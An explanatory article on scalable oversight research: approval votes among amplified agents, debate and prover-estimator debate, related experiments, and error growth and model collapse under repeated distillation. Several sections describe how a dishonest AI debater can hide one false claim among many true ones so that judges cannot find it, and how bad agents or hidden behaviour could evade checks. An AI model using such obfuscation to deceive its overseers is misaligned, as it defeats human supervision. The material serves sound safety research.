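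The objection shows that testing the smallest questions is not enough. Splitting may still be useful, since an attack that must work through many copies may be much harder to find. Christiano himself later concluded that this way of splitting could not work on its own, though he still thought the basic approach plausible.

### Tests to run before trusting a vote

A designer can learn a good deal about shared errors before adding more copies:

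1. **Get the right answers from somewhere else.** Kim and colleagues found that a model used as a judge overrates models less accurate than itself, because it marks their shared mistakes as correct. Goel and colleagues found that judges give higher scores to models whose mistakes resemble their own, even after allowing for accuracy. A related model is therefore a poor source of answers for this test.

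2. **Ask the failed questions again.** Suppose that 30 of 3,000 calls are wrong. If the errors are independent, asking those 30 questions again will usually produce no wrong answers or one. If 15 are wrong again, *r* is about 0.5, and no number of votes counts as more than two. Repeat this for each pair of models and each prompt that the vote will use.

3. **Compare the wrong answers.** Where there are many ways to be wrong, look for answers that match more often than chance allows. Read a few of them, because an ambiguous question needs rewriting, while an outdated document needs replacing.

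4. **Check the actual votes.** Find out how often unanimous answers are wrong, and compare the whole panel with its best member on questions that played no part in choosing that member. Then drop each member in turn. Kohli suggests caution when a panel's effective number of votes is less than half its size, which for nine voters means a correlation above 0.125.

5. **Give the copies bad material.** Put a false statement or a misleading instruction into a document that all of them read, and count how many follow it. Then put it into only one copy's document and see whether the others outvote that copy. For a system that splits its inputs, attack the whole system as well as single calls.

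6. **Use enough questions.** About 600 questions without one that always fails would show, with 95% confidence, that such questions make up less than 0.5% of the total. Getting down to the one in 13,000 that the running example needs for a 90% chance of containing no mistakes would take about 39,000 questions without a single such failure.

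## Correcting answers that cannot be settled by counting votes

Ten good engineers asked to plan a transit system may produce ten good but different plans. If we counted matching answers, no plan would have a majority.

In 2016 Paul Christiano proposed reliability amplification, a procedure for choosing among open-ended answers. It is meant for an agent that nearly always tries to help its user but, with a small probability *h*, works against her, whatever she asks. Inputs that make every copy of the agent work against her at once are a separate problem.

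### Three agents and an approval vote

For a single decision, the procedure is short:

1. Draw three agents at random.
2. Let them discuss the question for a while.
3. Each agent proposes an answer.
4. Each agent approves as many of the three proposals as it likes.
5. The group adopts the proposal with the most approvals, and picks at random if there is a tie.

If all three agents are good, whatever they choose is good. If two or more are bad, the group can do nothing about it, but this happens in only about 3*h*² of decisions, or one in 3,300 when *h* is 1%.

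That leaves the groups with exactly one bad agent, which occur with probability about 3*h*. A random pick would choose the bad proposal in a third of these cases, so the group would fail with probability about *h*, the same as a single agent. The procedure therefore helps only if good agents can recognise each other, or each other's good answers, better than chance. Christiano hoped that even a modest advantage would be enough, since a designer could repeat the procedure.

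A simple model shows how large the advantage has to be. Suppose good agents always approve both good proposals, the bad agent approves only its own, and each good agent separately has a probability *a* of being fooled into approving the bad one too. If both are fooled, the bad proposal wins by three approvals to two. If only one is, all three proposals tie at two. The bad proposal therefore wins with probability

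*a*² + 1/3 × 2*a*(1 − *a*) = (2*a* + *a*²)/3

When *a* is 10%, the group fails 7% of the time, about a fifth as often as a single agent. When *a* is 41%, the group fails a third of the time, which is no better than a single agent. Above 41%, the group would fail less often if it picked one agent's answer at random.

One reader of the proposal asked what could cause such a failure, other than inputs that turn every copy bad at once. A possible answer is that a model picks its words partly at random, so it may occasionally start on a bad course and stick to it. Three separate runs would rarely all do this.

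### Plans that another agent can continue

A sequence of decisions is harder to correct than a single one. Suppose three honest, competent engineers are designing a transit system together, and their first decision is which plot of land to buy. One has a tram network in mind, another a metro and the third a fleet of buses. The group buys the plot that suits the trams. The other two engineers don't know why the tram engineer wanted that plot or what she meant to do next, so they can't take over if she later goes wrong. The group effectively relies on her alone for every decision after the first.

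Christiano concluded that the agents must be able to do more than recognise good proposals. The group must be able to form a shared plan that does the same job as any plan one agent could form privately, and that any member can continue. It would also be enough if any two agents could form such a plan, as long as the third could judge between them when one later failed. In the example, the tram engineer would have to explain the whole network before the vote on the land, and her explanation might leave out something she knows only from experience.

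He added the approval vote to the code for ALBA, an early version of his amplification scheme, so that it runs just before each round of splitting questions. He then moved the problem in his notes from the list of things that would fail to the list of things that needed improvement.

### How this differs from ordinary redundancy

An engineer who triplicates a circuit can assume that the working copies will agree. Here the agents have to create agreement, and Christiano gave an example in which they cannot. Suppose a question has 99 good answers and one bad one, and each agent picks one of the hundred at random. If agents with different good answers have no way of agreeing with each other, they cannot single out the bad answer, because it is as likely to be picked as any other. The failure rate therefore cannot fall below 1%, however many samples are taken.

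The agents must also be about equally able. A group of three is about three times as likely as a single draw to include a bad agent, so when *h* is 1%, about 3% of groups include one. Unlike a faulty vacuum tube, a bad agent can try to persuade the other two. Even if it can't get its own proposal adopted, it can push the group towards the riskier of the two good ones. Good agents can counter this by preferring the safer proposal if they are about as able as the bad agent, but not if it is much cleverer and sees a danger that they miss. In the worst case, where a bad agent always gets its way, using three agents triples the failure rate.

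Finally, discussion leaves each agent less time to think about the question. Three agents with a day to answer must spend part of it explaining their own proposals and criticising the others. Triplicating a circuit takes three times as much hardware, but each copy remains as capable as before. Christiano did not know whether anything could make up for the agents' lost time.

### When correction keeps up with amplification

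Amplification makes an agent more capable and less reliable, and correction does the reverse. Christiano worked out when alternating the two improves both capability and reliability. Suppose one round of amplification raises capability by *D*′ and multiplies the failure rate by *R*′, and one round of correction lowers capability by *D* and divides the failure rate by *R*.

Suppose a designer uses *n* rounds of amplification and *m* rounds of correction. Capability rises overall if *nD*′ is greater than *mD*, so there can be at most *D*′/*D* corrections per amplification. The failure rate falls overall if *m* log *R* is greater than *n* log *R*′, so there must be at least log *R*′/log *R* corrections per amplification. Both conditions can hold only if the minimum is below the maximum, which means

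*D*′/log *R*′ > *D*/log *R*

The left side is the capability amplification gains per unit of reliability it loses, and the right side is the capability correction sacrifices per unit of reliability it restores.

Suppose amplification adds 5 units of capability and multiplies failures by 10, while correction removes 1 unit and divides failures by 3. The left side of the condition is then 5 and the right side is about 2.1, so progress is possible. One amplification followed by three corrections leaves the agent 2 units more capable, with 10/27 of its original failure rate. If amplification added only 2 units, no combination would both raise capability and lower the failure rate. Christiano thought the condition plausible but by no means certain. The condition also treats capability as a single number that changes by fixed amounts, which is a large simplification for open-ended work.

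Correction may become stronger as failures become rarer. If good agents never approve a bad proposal, the procedure turns a failure rate of *h* into about 3*h*², which Christiano regarded as roughly the best case. Suppose amplification multiplies failures by 10, as in his example of combining ten decisions. Amplifying once and then correcting once turns *h* into

3 × (10*h*)² = 300*h*²

The failure rate after one cycle is lower than the starting rate, *h*, only if *h* is below 1 in 300. Starting from 1 in 1,000, the failure rate falls to 1 in 3,300 after one cycle and 1 in 37,000 after two. Starting from 1 in 200, it rises to 1 in 133 and then 1 in 59. Using three amplifications for every correction would require a starting rate below 1 in 3 million.

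The best case, though, depends on good agents rarely being fooled. If each has a 10% chance of being fooled, correction divides small failure rates by only about 4.8, and the cycle roughly doubles the failure rate, however low it started. One correction per amplification is enough only if good agents are fooled less than about 5% of the time. At 10%, a second correction is enough, because two corrections divide the failure rate by about 23, but answering each question then takes nine amplified agents.

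The need for correction also depends on how the model learns. A model that imitates its overseer copies the occasional bad decision. But if the model learns from ratings and 1% of them are bad, the average rating of any action changes by only about 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. A terrible action still scores badly, so training on ratings already corrects some of the overseer's failures. Either way, errors in the training itself put a lower limit on the failure rate.

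In *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, Eliezer Yudkowsky objected that Christiano's answers to individual difficulties tended to make other difficulties worse. He saw no single choice of all the variables for which the whole scheme worked. The progress condition contains a conflict of this sort. A longer discussion should make good agents harder to fool, which raises *R*, but it also uses up thinking time, which raises *D*. The formula alone doesn't show whether any length of discussion satisfies the condition.

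### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

An approval vote relies on good agents noticing what is wrong with a bad proposal. They may be unable to do so if the proposal comes with a very long argument in which almost every step is sound.

Researchers encountered this problem while testing debate, a method that Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018. Two AI systems defend opposing answers before a human judge. Each claim rests on subclaims. The debaters choose one subclaim to contest, then one beneath it, and continue until they reach a claim simple enough for the judge to settle. Debate therefore checks a call tree by following one path through it. In the running example, the judge would follow five levels of splitting instead of reading 1,365 calls.

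*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes trials of the method with human debaters and human judges. The questions came from physics, and the judges had passed a test of critical reasoning but got at least one easy physics problem wrong. New rules stopped several dishonest tactics, such as using an ambiguous word and settling on its meaning later, when the debater knew which meaning would help. With AI debaters, the opponent could question a saved copy of the speaker that hadn't seen the rest of the debate. In the human trials, a teammate who had read only the earlier part took the copy's place.

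They found no remedy for what they called obfuscated arguments, which reach a false conclusion through a great many steps, only a few of them wrong. Both debaters know that the conclusion is false, but neither knows which steps are wrong.

A debater can use formal logic to hide a false assertion among many true ones. Suppose she has to defend a false claim *F*. She picks a statement *A* that is as likely to be true as false, and asserts both "*A*" and "if *A*, then *F*". If *A* is true, the second assertion is false. If *A* is false, the first assertion is false, and the second counts as true under the rules of logic. Exactly one is false, and nobody can tell which without knowing whether *A* is true. She can split both assertions again in a similar way, using new statements, so that exactly one of the four resulting assertions is false. After ten rounds of splitting, there are 1,024 assertions,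 only one of them false, and a judge who checks one at random has about a 0.1% chance of finding it.

Voting on each step doesn't help. Every copy of a model would correctly assign each assertion about a 99.9% chance of being true, so every step would pass unanimously even though the conclusion would be false.

The honest debater could point out that a mistake must exist somewhere, but a dishonest debater can say the same about a long, sound argument, and the judge has trouble telling the two situations apart. In both, one debater says the argument probably has no flaw, the other says it probably has one, and whichever step the judge checks turns out to be correct.

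Barnes and Christiano also give an example from cryptography. RSA-2048 is a very large number known to have factors that nobody has found. A dishonest debater who claims that it has none can pick a suitable number *X* and assert that there are no prime factors below *X* and none above it. An opponent who could say which half was wrong would be on the way to factoring the number. Barnes and Christiano don't think this exact trick would fool a judge for long, since searching for factors is an obvious way to hide a mistake. Their misleading physics arguments were harder to tell from honest ones, and they thought they could build such an argument for every physics question they studied.

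They concluded that a judge should trust a long argument only if checking steps at random would reveal a problem if there were one. The argument must therefore be short, or robust enough that only many mistakes could overturn it. In the formula for call trees, an argument in which every step is essential has an *s* of 1.

Iterated amplification has an equivalent problem, according to the discussion below the post. A call may split its question into subquestions that the model can't answer. An overseer who doesn't unpack the whole tree of subquestions can't always tell a bad tree of this kind from a good one that reaches the right answer.

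Unpacking an argument completely is rarely practical. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that an argument can be short in the terms an AI system uses but far too long to write out in steps a person could judge. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2024), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, designed a debate in which the honest side needs only a manageable number of steps, even against an opponent with vastly more computing power. But the debaters' work still grows in proportion to the length of the full argument that a person could check, so the design doesn't help when that argument is too long to produce.

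### Prover-estimator debate

In June 2025, the same three researchers proposed a different kind of debate in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. The opponent only has to give sensible probabilities for where the mistake might be, instead of having to find it. A July 2026 revision, with three more authors, corrected an error in the original theorem and changed one of its conditions.

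One system, the prover, answers the question and defends the answer. The other, the estimator, states probabilities. In the revised version, a debate runs as follows:

1. The prover answers yes or no, and the estimator gives a probability that the true answer is yes. The prover receives a small reward if a random draw from that probability matches its answer.
2. The prover says whether the estimate for the current claim is too high, too low or about right. It also splits the claim into a few subclaims that together settle it.
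3. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on one another.
4. The protocol draws a set of answers from those probabilities and works out what they imply for the current claim. If the result differs from the earlier estimate in the direction the prover named, the prover gains by the size of the difference. If it differs in the other direction, the prover loses by the same rule.
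5. The prover picks one subclaim, which becomes the current claim, and the process repeats with higher stakes.
6. At the bottom, the human judge settles the claim, and the protocol scores the estimate against the judge's verdict. The prover has to supply the evidence for this last step without seeing the rest of the debate, so it can't tailor the evidence to the path taken.

Whatever the prover gains, the estimator loses.

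Suppose the prover claims that a large number has no factors, when both sides know it is the product of two primes. The estimator gives the claim a probability of zero. The prover then divides the possible values of the smaller factor into ten ranges and asserts that each is empty. The estimator can't find the factor, but it can give each range a 10% chance of containing it, on the condition that exactly one does. Each assertion then has a 90% chance of being true, but the chance that all ten are true is still zero, matching the first estimate. If the estimator had treated the ranges as independent, it would have implied a 35% chance that all ten were empty, and the prover could have collected a reward for the contradiction.

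The prover now chooses one range, says that 90% is too low, and divides the range again. The estimator gives each new assertion a 99% chance of being true. When the judge finally checks a tiny range and finds no factor in it, the prover gains very little. In the rare cases where the range does contain the factor, the prover loses nearly the full stake, so on average it gains nothing.

### What the theorem promises

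The theorem has two halves. In the first, the prover knows the right answers to the question and to every subclaim it uses, and the argument is stable, meaning that small errors about the subclaims can't change the conclusion by much. A number *ρ* measures how stable it is, and a lower *ρ* is better. An honest prover can then expect a reward of at least

1/*ρ*^(*d* + 1)

where *d* is the number of levels of splitting, however powerful the estimator is. The second half covers provers that may lie. For every such prover there is an estimator, using only moderately more computation, that keeps the prover's average reward to at most

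P(the prover's answer is right)/*ρ*^(*d* + 1) + *η*

A prover that is right on 80% of questions earns at most 80% of what it could earn by always being right, apart from the allowance *η*. The designer can make *η* as small as they like, but a smaller *η* needs a larger estimator. So if the prover settles on its best strategy, knowing that the estimator will respond as well as it can, it will nearly always answer correctly.

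A prover with only unstable arguments can't profit from lying, though it may be unable to earn the honest reward. The designer can also use the reward to check whether training has worked. If the reward stays below the honest level, the prover hasn't learned to give right answers supported by stable arguments.

The conditions are demanding in practice. If *ρ* is 2, *d* is 5 and the designer wants the theorem to guarantee right answers to more than 95% of questions, stable arguments can be missing for at most about one question in 6,400. The prover can be unable to answer the subclaims for at most the same share of questions. The bound on the estimator's size also contains the factor 2^(3*q*), where *q* is the number of subclaims per split. This factor is 4,096 with four subclaims and about a billion with ten.

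The theorem also shows only that a good estimator exists. The proof constructs it by repeatedly correcting its probabilities against the true answers, which nobody has for the questions that matter. The theorem doesn't show whether ordinary training would find an estimator nearly as good. Its guarantee concerns average rewards, so the judge may still favour the wrong side in a particular debate.

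### Stable and unstable arguments

An argument is stable with value *ρ* if, whenever each subclaim has at most a probability *x* of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability *ρx* of being wrong, however the errors coincide. When errors are rare, *ρ* is much like *bs* for call trees, except that *ρ* allows for errors coinciding in the most damaging way.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* gives the example of a drug that two thirds of published studies support. Suppose 200 of 300 studies find the drug effective, and the claim is that most do. About 50 of the 200 would have to be wrong to remove the majority. If each has a 1% chance of being wrong, the worst case is that they are wrong in groups of 50. Each group is a quarter of the supporting studies, so the risk of losing the majority is at most 4%, and *ρ* is 4. If nine in ten studies supported the drug, *ρ*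 would be 2.25. A real debate would have to divide the studies into a few groups at a time, because of the factor 2^(3*q*).

A 300-step mathematical proof is the opposite case, because every step is essential. If each step has a 0.1% chance of being wrong and no two are ever wrong together, the proof has a 30% chance of being wrong. Here *ρ* is 300.

The estimator can exploit an unstable argument to beat an honest prover. Suppose the prover splits a correct proof into four parts, then splits each part into four, and so on for five levels. The estimator claims that the conclusion is certainly false and that exactly one of the four parts contains the error, with equal chances for each. Its estimate for each part is then off by only 25 percentage points. If it keeps dividing the error this way, its estimates are off by about 6 points at the next level and by 0.1 after five levels. The estimator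 has moved from a completely false claim to estimates very close to the truth without contradicting itself. An honest estimator uses the same method against an obfuscated argument.

The revised theorem still covers such a proof, but with *ρ* equal to 4. The number of debates needed before training produces any learning grows roughly as *ρ*^*d*. With *d* equal to 5, that is 1,024 debates, as many as it takes to find a single flaw by choosing subclaims at random. If *ρ* were 2, it would be 32. The revision suggests requiring proofs that a computer can check for mathematical claims, and keeping debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

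Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, note that enough independent evidence always makes a stable argument possible, through majority votes like von Neumann's. With three independent pieces of evidence that are each 90% likely to be right, the majority is wrong 2.8% of the time. If the pieces are not independent, the majority can be wrong up to 15% of the time. Brown-Cohen and Irving leave open whether a human judge could tell which case she is in. Tests for shared errors help somewhat, but they require questions with known answers.

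### Objections and replies

Beth Barnes, who led the work on obfuscated arguments, praised the mathematics but thought the result should change few minds about how serious the problem is. In her comments on the post, she said that the protocol doesn't solve the examples she originally gave, and that the paper's title was a little misleading. A judge could always avoid being deceived by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated, but the hard part was to do this without also rejecting long, honest arguments, and the stability requirement excludes many of those. Geoffrey Irving, one of the protocol's designers, agreed.

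How much this matters depends on how often people want answers that have no stable argument. Barnes allowed that the honest debaters in her trials may have used poor tactics, and might have won by relying more on independent lines of evidence. She also mentioned a likely counterexample from Christiano, in which a model learns to translate a language without ever seeing translations. The model may translate correctly without having a short argument for its translation that a person could follow. She would prefer a protocol that shows whether the debaters could find a flaw if one existed. A mathematician who understands a proof can quickly spot a false lemma, which is a reason to trust the proof even though every step is essential.

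Another commenter asked what happens if the prover knows where the flaw is and the estimator doesn't. Irving replied that the theory assumes two systems with similar knowledge, such as two copies of one model, and that he would expect the protocol to fail if the prover were much stronger. Christiano's approval vote needed equally able agents for a similar reason. Two copies of one model have equal abilities, but neither is likely to notice a mistake they share.

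Charlie Steiner raised the case of a judge with a consistent bias, such as finding gloomy claims improbable. The prover chooses the subclaims, so it could steer every debate towards claims that the judge gets wrong. The estimator would then lose points for either disagreeing with the judge or contradicting itself. Irving accepted that this is a serious problem, and pointed out that such a bias might lead to bad answers even if people could evaluate every branch of the argument. In that case, checking only some of the branches would not be safe either. Some protocols may resist certain kinds of bias, but this one has no general defence.

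### Experiments so far

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) describe what they call the first complete test of prover-estimator debate with trained language models. The prover and the estimator both started from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a very small model, and debated questions about passages often several thousand words long. Larger models, GPT-5-mini and Gemini Flash 2.0, replaced the human judge. Guan and Hou trained the estimator after every batch of debates to make its probabilities more accurate, and the prover after every fifth batch to earn more reward.

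The training did not produce truthful arguments. Either the prover learned to exploit the estimator's weaknesses, or both models settled into behaviour that conveyed nothing. Guan and Hou conclude that ordinary training may not be able to reach an equilibrium that is good in theory, and they say the small scale of the experiment doesn't fully explain the failure.

That conclusion is stronger than the experiment supports. The theorem assumes that the prover has the correct answers to its own subclaims, and a model with one billion parameters may not have them for passages of that length. Without training, the estimator sometimes failed even to output a valid probability. The estimator was also rewarded for accuracy, whereas the theorem has it minimise the prover's winnings. The result is still a warning that training may not find the estimator that the theorem proves exists.

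Larger models have done better in a simpler set-up. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal had one model propose a solution and a second agree or disagree, giving reasons. The two could then reply to each other before a weaker model judged the solution. In 2026 they compared this with consultancy, in which the proposer explains its solution without a critic. The table shows the change in the judge's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on right solutions and on wrong ones.

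| Debater and judge | Task | Change from consultancy, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 | 6.3 to 22.1 |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Logic | +13.1 | 4.8 to 21.2 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, 35B | Code | +14.3 | 10.8 to 17.5 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, 35B | Mathematics | +6.3 | 3.2 to 9.5 |
| gpt-oss-120B, 20B | Mathematics | +5.8 | 2.6 to 9.2 |
| gpt-oss-120B, 20B | Code | +1.1 | −1.1 to 3.1 |
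| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Mathematics | +2.3 | −0.8 to 5.2 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.7 | −3.9 to 2.4 |

Nearly all of the benefit came from the critic's first message. The judges seem to have relied heavily on the critic's opinion. For the larger Qwen pair, the judge's recall was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when it was wrong. Some of that gap is probably due to question difficulty, because a good critic is wrong mostly on harder questions.

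Julian Michael, who had worked on earlier debate experiments, commented that the set-up sounded more like a grader with extra help than a debate, because the critic was free to agree with the proposer. He also worried that the original scoring measure favoured debate. Elasky and colleagues accepted the first point and recalculated the results with other measures, which still showed a clear gain for the first five pairs in the table. The experiment shows that a capable critic can help a weaker judge notice mistakes. But the tasks had answers that a program could check, and the models were not trained to win, so it doesn't test what happens when a debater deliberately builds an argument whose flaw the critic can't find.

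Earlier results were mixed too. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes a study in which debate worked with skilled human debaters but not with GPT-4 in their place. It also reports that when debaters had no information the judge lacked, debate was not significantly better than asking the weak judge directly.

Irving thinks most experiments since 2020 have been too weak to detect obfuscated arguments. Barnes would like to see trials that test whether well-trained human judges who study each case closely reach the right answer with very high reliability. A small average improvement over a baseline would not be enough. Jacob Pfau, a colleague of Irving's, suggested a test in which debaters argue over whether a textbook proof uses a particular theorem, and the judge can't read the proof but the debaters can. A dishonest debater could offer a different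 valid proof, so checking its steps would not expose the lie. The honest debater would have to argue from what makes a proof natural, and Pfau said it was unclear what independent evidence for that would look like.

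## Keeping errors from growing over repeated distillation

Votes and debates can correct an answer before anyone relies on it. In iterated amplification, the corrected answers become training material, and training adds new mistakes. These spread further than a mistake in a single call because every copy of the model shares them. If the model learns to ignore maintenance costs, for example, ten copies voting on a transit estimate will agree on a figure that is too low, and the next model will train on it.

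### Two learners in one loop

The 2018 experiments by Christiano and colleagues used two models. One learned to answer questions. The other learned to imitate the hand-written program that stood in for the person, which reduced the number of questions that the program itself had to split. Four processes ran at the same time:

1. The program answered questions with the answering model's help and recorded every step.
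2. The imitator trained on these records.
3. The imitator took over the program's role and produced many more answers, again with the answering model's help.
4. The answering model trained on the imitator's answers.

The answering model therefore learned from an imitation of the program, and both models could add errors. The imitator had to keep learning because the replies it received changed as the answering model improved.

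Several features probably kept this loop steady. It called an average of the answering model's versions over about the last 1,000 training batches, which seemed to make training more stable in early tests. Problem size rose from 8 to 64, increasing only when the answering model matched at least 85% of its training answers. Some programs also checked their own work. For example, the program for finding the shortest route between two points got two suggestions for the next point, tested whether each was next to the starting point and, if both were, asked which was closer to the destination. This check is a restoring step, and whoever wrote it already knew how to solve the problem.

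The model could move on to harder problems while it still disagreed with its teacher on 15% of questions. It recovered, probably because it kept training on problems of every size and because elementary questions always received true answers. The experiments provide little evidence about how errors build up over many separate rounds, because training was continuous and the hardest shuffle questions were only four doublings beyond those the program could answer without help.

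### How much error a round can add

In the cycle built on Christiano's approval vote, amplification multiplies the failure rate *h* by 10 and correction turns the result into 300*h*², which is an improvement only if *h* is below 1 in 300. If training then adds *d*, one full round gives

*h*′ = 300*h*² + *d*

The failure rate stops changing when *h*′ equals *h*. The lower of the two solutions is the stable error level:

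*h* = (1 − √(1 − 1200*d*)) / 600

A steady failure rate exists only if *d* is at most 1 in 1,200, or 0.083%. When *d* is 0.05%, the failure rate settles at about 0.06% if it starts below about 0.27%. The table is for a model that starts with no failures.

| Rounds completed | 1 | 3 | 5 | 8 | 11 | 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training adds 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.06% | 0.06% | 0.06% | 0.06% | 0.06% |
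| Training adds 0.1% | 0.10% | 0.15% | 0.18% | 0.25% | 0.46% | 8.8% |

If *d* is above the limit, the failure rate never settles, but this takes a while to show. When training adds 0.1%, the rate rises by less than 0.02 percentage points per round between the third round and the sixth, which a designer could easily mistake for levelling off. The fifteenth round would ruin most answers. To be 95% confident that *d* is below the limit, the designer would need to test about 3,600 questions and find that training added no failures.

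A second correction in each round would raise the limit to about 0.7%, though each answer would then take nine amplified agents instead of three. All these figures assume that good agents never approve a bad proposal.

Training error does less damage if most mistakes are harmless. In the running example, when a wrong subanswer makes the call above it wrong 20% of the time, the error rate settles at 4.6% without any voting. If each level is a separate training round that adds half a percentage point of error, the rate settles at 6.7%.

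The formula also assumes that copies of the trained model fail independently. If they have all learned the same bad pattern, voting won't correct it. Suppose each round adds a shared failure on one question in a million, and each answer depends on ten calls, any of which can ruin it. After four rounds about 0.1% of answers fail, and after six rounds 11% do. Under these conditions, the error rate never settles at a low level, however small the shared error added each round. The designer has to make callers less sensitive to wrong subanswers, or find a check that does not share the mistake.

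### What chains of learners converge to

*Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents* (Griffiths and Kalish, 2007) analyzes what happens to a language when each generation learns it only from the one before. The learners start with a prior, a probability for each possible language, and update it using the sentences they hear. If each learner then picks a language at random, in proportion to the updated probabilities, the long-run frequency of each language matches its prior probability, whatever language the first speaker used. Giving each learner more sentences delays this outcome but doesn't change it.

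The same mathematics applies to other habits. Suppose a model can either ask for missing figures or guess them, and its earlier training makes guessing four times as likely as asking. Each new model sees one example from its predecessor, which reveals the predecessor's habit correctly 99% of the time. A model whose predecessor asks will also ask about 95% of the time. But if the first model asks, the chance that the model ten generations later also asks is 63%. After fifty generations it is 24%, and it approaches 20%, the probability set by earlier training alone.

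For a choice between two habits, let *u* be the chance that a learner switches from asking to guessing, and *v* the chance that it switches back. The long-run share of askers is

*v* / (*u* + *v*)

and each generation multiplies the distance from that share by 1 − *u* − *v*. In the example, *u* is 4.8% and *v* is 1.2%. If both equal *e*, this becomes the rule for a chain of witnesses who sometimes reverse a yes-or-no report.

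Griffiths and Kalish found that learners who always pick the most probable language behave differently, and that the amount of evidence then affects the outcome. In the example, such learners would follow the one case they saw, and the long-run share of askers would be 50%. But if the prior probability of asking were only 1 in 200, they would guess no matter what they saw, and asking would disappear in one generation. Always picking the most probable option can therefore weaken a bias or make it total. Language models may well have a similar pull towards what earlier training favoured, though they are not exact Bayesian learners, as models that repeatedly rewrite a text drift towards a preferred style.

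Convergence can also be useful. *Compositionality and systematicity emerge from iterated learning in deep linear networks* predicts that successive learners trained on generated data can converge on a well-structured dataset. That prediction comes from simplified linear networks and may not hold for ordinary ones.

The pull towards the prior is this strong only because each model learns solely from its predecessor. If each model in the example instead has a 10% chance of learning from the original asker, the long-run share of askers rises from 20% to 69%.

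### Models trained on their predecessors' output

Model collapse is the decline of models that train on the output of earlier models. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) demonstrated it using a small language model, OPT-125m, and Wikipedia text. The model wrote the next 64 tokens after each 64-token passage, and the next generation of the model trained on these continuations.

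Training on the real text lowered perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts real text better, from 115 to 34. When later generations trained without any of the original text, they still learned part of the task but lost some performance, "from 20 to 28 perplexity points". When each generation also received a random 10% of the original text, the loss was minor. The comparison isn't clean, because the models that kept some original text also trained for ten passes through the data instead of five.

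The decline is easier to see in the samples. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the first model continued with a muddled account of church architecture. The model nine generations later produced a list of jackrabbits with black, white, blue, red and yellow tails. Penalising repetition did not help, and it doubled the perplexity.

Rare cases disappear first. If something occurs on average once in 1,000 samples and the next model trains on 1,000 samples, there is a 37% chance that none of them contains it. Later generations then cannot learn it from their predecessors. In a call tree, the rare case might be a subquestion that makes no sense, where the right reply is to say so. Larger samples reduce this loss. However, Shumailov and colleagues describe other errors that remain even with unlimited data, because a model may be too simple to represent the data or its learning procedure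 may favour some patterns.

Their experiments mostly discarded old data. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) compared this with keeping all of it. They trained sequences of small language models (9 to 125 million parameters) on simple children's stories. When each generation's stories replaced the previous ones, prediction error rose for every model, and faster at a lower sampling temperature. When the new stories were added to all the earlier ones, including the originals, the error stayed level or fell. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the original stories, so the benefit came from keeping data from outside the chain, even though people had not written it.

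For images of faces, error still rose when all the data was kept, though much more slowly than when it was replaced. The generated faces also lost details such as glasses.

For a simple linear model, Gerstgrasser and colleagues also calculated how the error grows. Let *c* be the average squared error of the first model, which trains on real data. Their formulas give:

| Generations | Replace old data | Replace old data with a growing amount of new output | Keep everything |
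|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | *c* | *c* | *c* |
| 10 | 10*c* | 2.9*c* | 1.5*c* |
| 100 | 100*c* | 5.2*c* | 1.6*c* |

If the designer keeps the data from every generation, the squared error never exceeds π²/6 (about 1.64) times *c*. The *i*-th generation supplies only 1/*i* of the data, so its random errors add *c*/*i*² to the squared error, and these terms never sum to more than *c*π²/6. The third column shows that having more data explains only part of the benefit.

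The result depends on each generation's errors being random and independent. If every generation after the first instead adds the same bias, then with replacement the biases add up, and the tenth generation is off by nine times the bias of a single generation and the hundredth by 99 times. Keeping all the old data reduces these figures to 1.9 and 4.2, which slows the growth but doesn't stop it, because the sum of 1/*i* grows without limit.

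If everything is kept, synthetic data also eventually outnumber the original data. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) points out that the final model then does worse than one trained only on real data, and proposes weighting the data to counter this. Another option is to keep adding new real data, which prevented collapse in earlier work summarised in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025).

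### How training on amplified answers differs

In the collapse experiments, each model trained on its predecessor's output. An amplified system should give better answers than the model inside it, because it combines several calls to that model with a person's judgement and any facts the person looks up. Christiano and colleagues discarded each training answer after about ten uses, which resembles replacing old data, and accuracy still rose. Replacing data therefore need not cause collapse if the new answers are better than the old ones.

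But amplification improves only what the person's questions cover. If no subquestion mentions maintenance, the amplified cost estimate will leave it out, just as the model's own estimate did. The collapse results are a better guide to what happens to the things the person neglects, such as rare kinds of question, habits of wording and unnoticed biases.

Designers also have less original data to train on. In ordinary distillation, as CeSIA describes it, the student trains on both the teacher's output probabilities and the original training data. Questions that no person can answer have no original answers to include. The designer can keep only the easier questions and the records of how people split the harder ones into smaller ones.

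### The dispute over imperfect imitation

In 2018, Eliezer Yudkowsky challenged Christiano on what happens when a model imitates a trustworthy person imperfectly. An exact copy would be as trustworthy as the person, which Yudkowsky found promising, but he wanted to know how quickly trustworthiness falls as the copy gets worse. He thought this depended on the kind of imperfection. A copy that behaved exactly like Christiano with a slightly lower IQ would still be fairly safe, but one that merely passed for human would offer no assurance about anything people couldn't detect.

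Yudkowsky illustrated hidden behaviour with a program that solves a Rubik's Cube but also manipulates the computer's memory to send out mobile-phone signals. Testing whether it solves the cube would not reveal the signals. Repeated distillation makes the problem harder, because the next model imperfectly imitates a group of imperfect copies. He also argued that imitating someone exactly takes more ability than outperforming them. Copying a Go master's style so well that a scholar can't tell the difference, for example, is harder than beating him. A model that can copy a person almost perfectly might therefore already be dangerous.

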